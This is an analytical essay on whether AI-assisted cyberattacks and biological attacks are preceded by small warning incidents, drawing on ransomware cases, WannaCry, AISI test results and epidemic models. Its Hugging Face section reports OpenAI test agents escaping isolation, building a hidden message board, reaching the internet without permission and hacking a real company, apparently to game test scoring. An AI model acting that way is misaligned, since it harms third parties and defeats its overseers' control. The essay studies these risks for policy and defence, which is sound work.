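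If this were the only effect, AI would add small incidents faster than large ones, and using the old ratio to estimate the number of large attacks from the number of small ones would give too high a figure. But attacks on suppliers have the opposite effect. In another of the ShinyHunters cases, the compromise of one software company led to the theft of data from thousands of its customers. The published cases include both effects and do not show which is stronger.

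Quick feedback also keeps many incidents small. An attacker finds out in seconds whether a stolen password works, and a defender who notices the attempt can change the password the same day. Complaints to the FBI in 2025 helped it identify 63 new ransomware variants. But attackers are getting feedback faster. The Russian espionage operation used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to rebuild it if they had. Anthropic thinks capable attackers could now, at least in theory, adapt faster than defenders can write new detection rules.

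Losses from fraud and cyberattacks are often harder to repair than is usually assumed. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved in 3,900 cases of attempted theft, or 58 percent. But the frozen money equaled only about 3 percent of all losses reported that year, and most complaints never went through this process. Insurance and backups can make up for many other losses, but a retired person who loses their life savings may never recover them.

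### Whether anyone used the warnings

In March 2025 an elderly home buyer in Missouri received an email that appeared to come from a title company and gave fraudulent instructions for wiring $1.3 million. After the victim complained, the FBI got banks to freeze the account that had received the money. The next month a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the freeze, the receiving bank contacted the sending bank to check the payment, and the sending bank recalled the money.

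This worked because both frauds used the same bank account and the first victim's complaint reached people who could freeze it. AI developers have a harder task because attackers can change their methods or move to another company's model. After the extortion case of August 2025, Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for that kind of activity and shared technical details with partners. After the ransomware case, it introduced new ways to detect people uploading, modifying or generating malware on its platform.

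In mid-September 2025, weeks after it published those cases, Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign. Like the extortionist, the spies had lied about the purpose of their work. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but by then the spies had broken into some of their targets. Over ten days the company investigated, banned accounts and notified affected organisations. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

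These measures did not keep the 2026 attackers off Anthropic's platform. Bans do little against people who use stolen access, as the hacktivist did for a month. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate also did so for about three weeks, using one victim's access to Claude to attack other organisations. Anthropic again banned accounts, shared intelligence and strengthened its safeguards, but it does not publish attack rates from before and after each change, so outsiders cannot tell whether a new classifier prevented attacks or drove attackers elsewhere.

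In October 2024, a North Korean group known for infecting software developers' computers through fake job interviews opened four Claude accounts. Some of its internet addresses and domains had already appeared in reports by Google and another security company. Anthropic reported the following year that automated checks had banned two of the accounts before anyone typed a prompt, and that the group had abandoned the other two. Anthropic's success in keeping the group from using Claude depended on warnings from other companies. But the group's campaign continued without Claude and, according to outside researchers, went on to compromise more than 140 victims.

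Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity between December 2025 and August 2026 on Fable and Mythos, its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. The safeguards may have worked, but attackers may also have found that weaker models were good enough. The cases from those months show that attackers could do a lot of damage with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

Since January 2024, the FBI's Operation Level Up has looked for people who are being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment scams and warned them. In 2025 it used complaint data to find and notify 3,780 victims, 78 percent of whom had not realised they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million. Victims of such scams still reported losing $7.2 billion that year, and losses from all investment fraud rose from $6.6 billion to $8.6 billion.

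## Whether a cyber catastrophe could come without small incidents first

The extortionist and the hacktivist in Anthropic's reports had to break into each victim separately, and each reached fewer than twenty known organisations in about a month. This gave people a chance to notice before the numbers got much larger. The strongest argument against calling cyber offence a graded domain is based on attacks that can reach many victims without separate break-ins, either because the software spreads by itself or because thousands of organisations depend on the same program.

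### WannaCry and NotPetya

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began locking computers around the world and demanding payment. It spread by copying itself through a flaw in Windows, and within a few days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and forced the health service to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The British government later put the cost to the service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage range from a few hundred million dollars to $4 billion. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, probably limited the damage by registering a web address that same day, which turned out to work as an off switch.

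NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its makers, whom the American and British governments identified as the Russian military, hid it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. It then spread through the networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. Merck lost about $870 million, FedEx about $400 million and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. The program displayed a ransom demand, but it had no working way to unlock the data, even for victims who paid. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion, which is ten times California's figure for a catastrophe but far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

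WannaCry and NotPetya came after plenty of general warning. Microsoft had published a patch for the Windows flaw on 14 March, 59 days before WannaCry. In April a group called the Shadow Brokers released a tool for exploiting the flaw, apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency. England's health service had sent hospitals urgent notices to install the patch. NotPetya exploited the same flaw, among other means of spreading, six weeks after WannaCry had shown the danger. Experts still cite a much earlier piece of self-spreading code, the Morris worm of 1988, as a case of simple software getting out of control, as they did at a 2025 meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026).

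Small incidents preceded both WannaCry and NotPetya. The security company Symantec later found that earlier versions of WannaCry had infected a handful of organisations from February onwards. ESET, another security company, found that the group behind NotPetya had used the same accounting program in May to distribute different ransomware, mostly inside Ukraine. But the early WannaCry could not spread by itself across the internet, and that ability caused most of the later damage. An analyst who understood the early version perfectly would have expected a few more victims each month. Instead, the harm went from a handful of organisations to 150 countries with no intermediate stage.

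Shared software can also cause widespread harm without smaller incidents first, even when there is no attacker. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on computers at many large companies, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it had already disrupted airlines and hospitals. An attacker who took control of such an update could presumably do more damage.

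### Sudden jumps in ability

Attackers may also improve so quickly that last year's incidents are a poor guide to next year's. The clearest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and no defenders. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

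No model had completed all 32 steps before April 2026. In AISI's first tests that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then available only to selected organisations, did so in three of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, which it did in three of ten attempts.

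Part of the jump may arise because success rates multiply across steps. Suppose a model has to get 32 steps right in a row, with no retries. If it gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it completes about 3 percent of its runs (0.9^32). At 97 percent, it completes about 38 percent. A count of completed attacks alone would therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, even if the model improved steadily. For this reason, AISI also counts the steps each model completes, which gives earlier warning. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, for instance, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with an Anthropic model from February 2026 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

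Even with these measurements, AISI has underestimated how quickly models improve. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the two spring models beat even that trend. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

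On 1 December AISI announced that two models had taken over the network in its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The models also devised techniques that AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

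The conditions favoured the models, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was responding, one of Windows' main protections was off, and a configuration error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy technology chief, thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

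The results support the case for sudden jumps, but they are also a kind of warning, because AISI measured the ability before it had seen any criminal use it. Each run cost a few hundred dollars. Jasper Götting, who leads AI research at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tells The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments.

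### How long defenders have

A jump in models' scores on a government test does no harm until attackers can use a model that capable. Developers can delay that with safeguards, but only until someone publishes a comparable model with open weights. AISI found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare, but does not know whether open models will match the latest jumps as quickly. The NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027.

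On 27 August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. They named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely victims. They asked every organisation to fix its worst weaknesses, governments to pay for defence, and AI developers to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents. The signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some of them sell security products, so they had a commercial interest in raising the alarm.

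Government agencies, which had less to gain, gave much the same warning. Professional Security's *Five Eyes on AI* reports that in June the cyber agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. They were especially worried about industrial systems, which operators update slowly. Britain's agency, the NCSC, now tells organisations to repair flaws within hours. In 2017 many English hospitals had not installed Microsoft's repair after 59 days. A small attack that reveals a flaw gives little useful warning to a hospital that needs two months to repair it if a large attack follows two days later.

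So far, though, attacks of every size have continued to appear, including serious ones that fall well short of the worst case. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its help and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that recent victims of AI-assisted attacks include the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Attackers have also used what looked like an AI-generated script against some American water systems.

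Judgements about attackers can go out of date within months, which weakens them as a basis for forecasts. The fifty or so experts who met in July 2025 broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been incremental, since old methods were still making them plenty of money. Four months later, Anthropic described the Chinese espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the tactical work. Clarke's *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers* reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, argued in April 2026 that the new models were "not finding new attacks", only exposing more weaknesses. Horne's description may still fit most real attacks, but it no longer covers everything the models can do in AISI's tests.

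### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No person had directed them to attack it, so this was not misuse. OpenAI was testing, with reduced safeguards, how well its models could exploit software flaws, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents' main aim was to work out how OpenAI was scoring the test. Its three investigators spent six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, so both counts are approximate.

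The Hugging Face break-in closely fits the conditions for a precursor of a larger accident with AI agents. It was fairly small. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Its causes, such as training that had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles, could also produce something much worse. Hugging Face also noticed the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to KQED.

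The break-in is only a partial precursor of misuse. A criminal could use the same abilities to find unknown flaws and coordinate hundreds of agents, and OpenAI expects that others may do so deliberately as such models spread. But the break-in is almost no evidence of how many criminals would try, or whether they could get such a model without its safeguards. The agents that did most of the damage ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

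The break-in had its own precursors, and OpenAI failed to act on them. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July the security team repaired part of the system, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. The agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the people handling the July problem did not know how significant the messages were. The company already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says the monitoring system in use by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it had improved that system with the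 benefit of hindsight.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and required reasoning monitors for tests in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The British government began considering a system for reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objects in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plan has no timetable and might cover only the organisations attacked, not AI developers.

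On 16 November California sued OpenAI. Attorney general Rob Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state wants a court to order changes, take any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

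The complaint also states that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the company reported these cases itself and that not all of them were cyberattacks. Researchers could learn far more from 80 cases than from one, if they could study them all. But a developer may report less if its own reports are used as evidence against it. METR's investigators were aware of a similar danger, that a critical report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, although they stand by their conclusions.

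### Repair, defence and the size of the worst case

Engineers can restore computers after a cyberattack, and people often cite this as a reason to consider cyberattacks less dangerous than biological ones. Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in roughly ten days after NotPetya. But the attack had destroyed nearly every copy of the directory that controlled access to the company's network, and one survived only because a power cut had taken an office in Ghana offline. Recovery would take much longer if attackers damaged equipment such as large transformers, which can take months to replace.

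Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Two British pilot schemes have used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems. Experts at the 2025 meeting expected AI to help defenders close flaws faster than attackers could exploit them, although they thought people would remain easy to deceive. Safeguards on models can hinder defenders. During the break-in at Hugging Face, the company first tried to use a leading American laboratory's model, but its restrictions on cyber work hampered staff, so they turned to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Fortune, 2026). Because that model was open, no developer could have withdrawn it from an attacker.

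The best-known attacks have cost billions of dollars but caused few deaths. Researchers at Imperial College London found no rise in deaths at the English hospitals that WannaCry infected. Insurers also have to consider much worse attacks than those that have happened. In 2015 Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge modelled an attack on the American power grid that leaves 93 million people without electricity. They estimated the cost at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, and expected some deaths as health and safety systems failed. In 2023 they estimated that an attack on a major payments system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, a weighted average of versions ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

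The worst of these figures falls within the range of estimates that Anthropic collected for COVID-19's lost output. A cyberattack could therefore conceivably cost as much as a pandemic, though it would probably kill fewer people. The scenarios are much less useful for judging how likely such an attack is, because the researchers assumed that it would succeed and then calculated the losses.

Forecasts built on ordinary cybercrime have the opposite weakness. Anterola and colleagues calculate the harm that AI adds by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the harm per success. In their main calculations, AI raises the first two but not the harm per success. This is reasonable for a gang that uses AI to attack more dental practices, but it would miss a change like the one in WannaCry, where a program that had been harming a few organisations became able to harm thousands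 at once. The paper's more general formula allows the harm per success to rise, but somebody would have to estimate by how much, and small incidents provide little evidence for that estimate.

### The speed of attack and the speed of response

Suppose investigators notice an attack when it has cost $1 million, and the damage then doubles at a steady rate. It passes $1 billion after ten doublings, which gives defenders ten months to stop it if the damage doubles every month, but only ten hours if it doubles every hour. For a bank that needs a day to freeze an account, a slow fraud becoming slightly faster would make little difference, but the hourly attack would pass $1 billion before the bank could act.

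If a response takes time *r* and the damage doubles every *d*, the damage grows by a factor of 2^(*r*/*d*) before the response takes effect. AI that made both attackers and defenders twice as fast would leave this factor unchanged. But defenders have delays that AI cannot easily shorten. A power company may have to test an update and wait for a planned shutdown before installing it, while an attacker can accept the risk of breaking things. AI could therefore speed up attacks on such a company much more than it speeds up the company's response.

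Fraud seems likely to keep causing harm gradually, because criminals usually have to persuade each victim and move the money through banks, which gives people time to intervene. Most targeted break-ins also give defenders time to intervene, though that time is shrinking. A self-spreading attack on widely used software could cause widespread damage without a smaller version coming first, so defenders may have to rely on published flaws and on tests such as AISI's for warning. How much time they have also depends partly on how quickly they install patches. A hospital that installed Microsoft's patch within a day of its release had 58 days to spare before WannaCry, while one that took two months installed it too late.

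## Why the first successful biological attack could be the catastrophe

The WannaCry ransomware did little harm until it could spread by itself. A contagious disease spreads by itself from the first patient, so a deliberate release might skip the stages at which a growing cyberattack attracts attention. The attackers would also have to complete a long series of tasks before they could hurt anyone. For both reasons, small, visible attacks are less likely to come first, though they still could.

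### A chain in which every step must succeed

A thief who breaks into a company's network but never reaches its most valuable data can still sell the passwords they found. But a group that has only partly developed a biological weapon has harmed nobody, and outsiders may have nothing to notice.

Suppose such a project has six steps, all of which must succeed, and the group has a 30 percent chance of completing each one. Its chance of finishing is 0.3^6, or about 0.07 percent (one in 1,400). If an AI model doubles the group's chance at every step to 60 percent, its chance of finishing rises 64-fold, to about 4.7 percent (one in 21). If the model doubles the chance at only three steps, the chance of finishing rises eightfold, to about 0.6 percent.

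Anterola and colleagues use this structure for cyberattacks and call it an AND-gate model, because the attacker must complete every step. In this model, if 10,000 groups each had a 30 percent chance of completing each step, 7,000 would give up at the first step, 24 would reach the last and seven would finish. Failures would be hard to see because most would happen early, when there is least to find.

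Real attempts are far rarer than that. If one group tried each year, the average wait for a success would be about 1,400 years without AI and 21 years with it, so a decade without one would be likely either way.

The simple multiplication can be badly wrong if the 30 percent is an average over very different groups. Suppose half the groups are skilled and complete each step 60 percent of the time, while the other half always fail at the first. The average for the first step is still 30 percent. But only skilled groups go on to the second, so 2.3 percent of all groups finish (0.3 × 0.6^5), 32 times as many as the simple multiplication gives. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out differences between types of attacker and correlations between stages.

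Retrying failed steps also raises a group's odds. With three tries at each step, a group has a 66 percent chance of completing any one step and an 8 percent chance of completing all six. These figures assume that the group can tell which step went wrong. Each new try takes time and gives others another chance to notice.

The multiplication also helps defenders. A safeguard that cuts the chance of completing one step from 60 percent to 6 percent makes the whole project ten times less likely to succeed, even if it doesn't affect the other five steps. The safeguard helps much less if attackers can complete that step another way. If two independent routes each work 30 percent of the time, the chance that at least one works is 51 percent, and blocking one of them completely only lowers that to 30 percent.

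A safeguard also works only if it is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and one setting turned off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts, and staff found no clearly concerning misuse in those they read. In August, it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

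### Whether hands-on work remains the bottleneck

Sceptics use the same arithmetic to argue that AI changes little. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that seven steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, give less than a 1 percent chance of overall success. Olvera argues that AI helps with research and planning, but most of the difficult steps are physical and depend on skills that take years of practice to learn, so the overall odds would remain extremely low even if a chatbot made some steps easier.

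This argument gives good reason to think most attempts would fail, but weaker reason to think AI adds little risk. In the six-step example, suppose AI makes three steps certain but doesn't help with the three physical steps, which stay at 30 percent each. The chance of finishing is then 2.7 percent, which is still low but 37 times the original chance, and expected harm rises by the same factor. If the physical steps have only a 3 percent chance each, however, help with the other steps cannot raise the total above about one in 37,000. The risk AI adds therefore depends largely on how hard the physical work is for the people who might attempt it, and on whether AI can teach it.

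Anthropic accepts a version of the sceptics' reasoning for nuclear and radiological weapons. Its February report focuses on chemical and biological weapons because knowledge can speed up their development much more, whereas access to materials is a tighter limit on nuclear and radiological ones.

The evidence on hands-on skill is mixed. In a trial with 153 novices, four of those using AI and five of those with only the internet completed the core laboratory tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. This result seems to support Olvera, but Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice. Lack of practice was therefore not the only obstacle, and newer models give better advice.

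Some biosecurity researchers think it was never safe to rely on attackers' lack of practical experience. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of collective laboratory experience to argue that their profession may be relying on it too heavily. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn of a false sense of security and cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. His case is evidence that a determined person can do difficult practical work, although biology may be difficult in different ways from chemistry.

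A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks takes a middle position, arguing that any release of an AI-designed virus would, for now, need a trained technician, but that tens of thousands of people have the training and automated laboratories will probably become more common in the 2030s. If so, the need for skill protects the world mainly because trained people hardly ever want to commit mass murder.

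Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes the same point about how rarely motive and expertise coincide. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who fears that a powerful AI would lend intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people. On this view, AI could increase the danger without creating any new would-be attackers, by giving existing ones abilities they lack.

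In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tries to quantify this for attacks by one to five people. The model multiplies six factors: the number of people of each type, the share with the technical ability, the share who could avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt would start an epidemic, and the number of people the epidemic would kill. Righetti estimates the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.15 percent without advanced AI. The estimate rises to about 1 percent with a future AI that greatly improves science graduates' laboratory skills and helps them plan, assuming no new safeguards.

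In this scenario the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people are not trained biologists, and Righetti assumes they are less likely to try. Expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year if only the ability of science graduates increased, and below 33,000 if only willingness to attack increased, but they could exceed 100,000 if both did. Both may increase together, because people may be more willing to attempt an attack once it looks achievable.

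These figures are rough. Righetti's 90 percent range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to nearly 13 percent a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, so their estimates do not independently confirm the model's.

### Why outbreaks end up very small or very large

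A disease's basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one patient infects when everyone else is susceptible. If R0 is below one, each round of infections is smaller on average than the one before, and the outbreak is certain to die out. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the average size of such an outbreak as 1/(1 − R0), including the first patient. That is two people if R0 is 0.5, and ten if it is 0.9.

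If R0 is above one, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs short of people to infect or they change their behaviour. It can also die out early by luck, for instance because the first patient happens to stay at home. In the simplest model, an infected person's next event is either infecting someone or recovering, with odds of R0 to 1. Let *q* be the chance that an outbreak starting from one patient dies out. If the patient recovers first, it is over. If the patient infects someone first, there are two patients, and both of their chains of infection must die out, which has probability *q*². So

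*q* = 1/(R0 + 1) + *q*² × R0/(R0 + 1),

and the solution below one is *q* = 1/R0. With *n* patients at the start, all *n* chains must die out, so the chance is (1/R0)^*n*. For infected travellers arriving in a country where nobody is immune, this gives:

| R0 | Chance of dying out early, one traveller | Chance of dying out early, five travellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 13% |
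| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.4% |

Outbreaks that don't die out early usually become very large. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2020), in *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?*, simulated a disease with an R0 of 2 in a population of 1,000, starting with one patient. Virtually every outbreak infected either 1 to 20 people or 700 to 860. Data breaches come in all sizes, so analysts can try to estimate the number of large ones from the number of medium ones, but the simulation produced almost no medium outbreaks on which to base such an estimate.

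The size of a large outbreak depends on how many people are in contact with one another. When plague reached the English village of Eyam in 1665, the residents quarantined themselves. Most accounts say that 250 to 260 of about 350 people died, although Thompson and colleagues cite models in which only about 30 were infected at once. In a world connected by air travel, a disease may be able to reach billions of people.

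The simulation leaves out any attempt to stop the disease, and in reality medium-sized outbreaks occur because health workers intervene. The first Ebola outbreak of 2018 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo ended after 53 cases. SARS infected about 8,000 people in 2003 before isolation and quarantine stopped it. Natural epidemics have come in many sizes, and according to one study that Righetti cites, the sizes of those since 1600 follow a Pareto distribution, a form of power law. Governments can learn a good deal from natural epidemics about how to respond, but almost nothing about how many people are trying to start one deliberately.

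A natural disease can also give more warning than an attack, because an attacker might make only one attempt. One with an R0 of 1.1 would die out after ten of every eleven introductions, so doctors might see many small clusters before a major epidemic.

That one attempt would probably not cause a catastrophe. Righetti puts the chance that a release would lead to more than 10,000 deaths at about 20 percent, with a range from 10 to 40. A failed first release might then provide the early warning that biological attacks are supposed to lack, but only if somebody recognised a small cluster of illness as a failed attack. The 20 percent estimate is weak, because it relies heavily on private conversations with experts, and the people Righetti surveyed were sharply divided on a closely related question.

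### Slow recognition, fast spread and permanent damage

The start of a large outbreak looks much like the start of a small one. As *Estimating the Probability of a Major Outbreak* explains, vaccination campaigns and quarantines are too expensive and disruptive to use for every outbreak, but they work best before health authorities know whether they are necessary. To prepare for a severe influenza outbreak, the British government stockpiled about 40 million units of antiviral drugs between 2006 and 2013, at a cost of £424 million. It needed only 2.4 million units and was severely criticised.

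A deliberate outbreak may also take longer to detect because the first patients may go to different hospitals with symptoms that resemble those of common illnesses, and the attackers may say nothing. If each patient infects two others within five days, one case leads to 64 new cases in the sixth round of infection, after 30 days, and 4,096 in the twelfth, after 60 days. Health workers might be able to trace the contacts of 64 people, but they would struggle with 4,096, especially if some had already travelled abroad.

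COVID-19 crossed borders about that quickly. The first known patients fell ill in China in December 2019, and Thailand confirmed a case on 13 January. By the end of March most countries had cases, including many that had closed their borders.

WannaCry struck after a patch was available, whereas the COVID-19 pandemic began without a vaccine. Developing, testing and authorising the first vaccines took most of a year, which was very fast for a vaccine. Anthropic doubts that AI-assisted countermeasures could outweigh the AI-assisted risks from novel weapons. Medical research could prove Anthropic wrong, but a new vaccine would still have to reach billions of people.

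Maersk rebuilt its computers in about ten days after the NotPetya cyberattack, but deaths from an epidemic can't be reversed. A virus that becomes established in humans may also keep circulating for decades after the emergency ends.

### COVID-19 as a yardstick

Developers often use COVID-19 to indicate the scale of harm they have in mind. Righetti puts its toll at about 20 million excess deaths over three years, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal times. Anthropic quotes an earlier estimate of 7 to 13 million. Official counts are lower because many victims never had a test.

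The cost in money depends on what is included. Anthropic quotes a forecast of $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024, made later than the forecasts mentioned above. Disrupted schooling may cost another $10 trillion to $17 trillion in future earnings and productivity. One estimate of the total harm to the United States alone is $16 trillion, but it includes a monetary value for deaths and poor health, so it isn't comparable with the figures for output.

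A deliberate epidemic could be less deadly than COVID-19 or much deadlier. Righetti assumes an average of 2.5 million deaths if one takes hold, an eighth of COVID-19's toll. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 2 percent of the world's population by one estimate, which today would be more than 160 million people. Such extreme cases raise the average considerably. Most of the distributions Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

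### Weapons that do not spread from person to person

The argument from contagion doesn't apply to every biological weapon. Toxins are poisons made by living things, and people cannot infect one another with them. Some microbes also make people ill without passing readily between them. Their R0 is at or near zero, so the outbreak consists of the people exposed at the start. An attacker who reaches a tenth as many people does roughly a tenth of the harm, whereas with a contagious disease, infecting one person could lead to the same epidemic as infecting ten.

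Harm from non-contagious weapons is therefore less all-or-nothing, but small attacks need not come first. Attackers must still complete the chain of steps, and a group might work unseen for months before a first attack that killed hundreds. Such a toll would far exceed California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, though it would be tiny compared with that of COVID-19. Righetti leaves these weapons out of the model and says they need separate analysis.

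Chemical weapons are similar in this respect. Anthropic expects that they could reach catastrophic scale only through many smaller attacks, which others could detect in time. This is one of its reasons for concentrating on biological threats with pandemic potential. The company consulted outside experts on its threat models, but its February report gives no data to support this expectation.

The claim is convincing for a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19. If each chemical attack killed 1,000 people, it would take 20,000 attacks to kill 20 million, and no group could go unnoticed for that long. The claim is much less convincing at lower thresholds. In 1984, an accidental gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, most of them within days. A single deliberate release on that scale would meet California's definition of a catastrophe many times over, and would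 probably meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, even if no smaller attacks came before it.

Anthropic's argument also depends on the smaller attacks being spread out in time, and on investigators understanding the early ones quickly enough to prevent the rest. A Japanese religious cult carried out a chemical attack in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, almost nine months before it attacked the Tokyo subway, but the police at first suspected an innocent local man.

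## Whether biological misuse has warnings of its own

A year before its chemical attack on Matsumoto, the cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to start an anthrax outbreak in a Tokyo neighbourhood. Nobody died, but neighbours reported mist from the roof of the cult's building and a foul smell that made some people vomit. A first-event domain is supposed to lack small, visible failures like this, so biological misuse may have more in common with cybercrime than we would expect from calculations of how disease spreads.

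### The argument that small misuse comes first

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety policies, called biological and cyber misuse "relatively low-stakes", at least when the developer hosts the model and can withdraw it. Stein-Perlman's reason was that "probably small-scale misuse will happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse".

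Stein-Perlman gives the argument only one sentence, but a good deal of evidence supports it. Small biological attacks do happen. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 and 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015, or about one of each per year. Many were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody, and only one of the terrorist incidents killed anyone.

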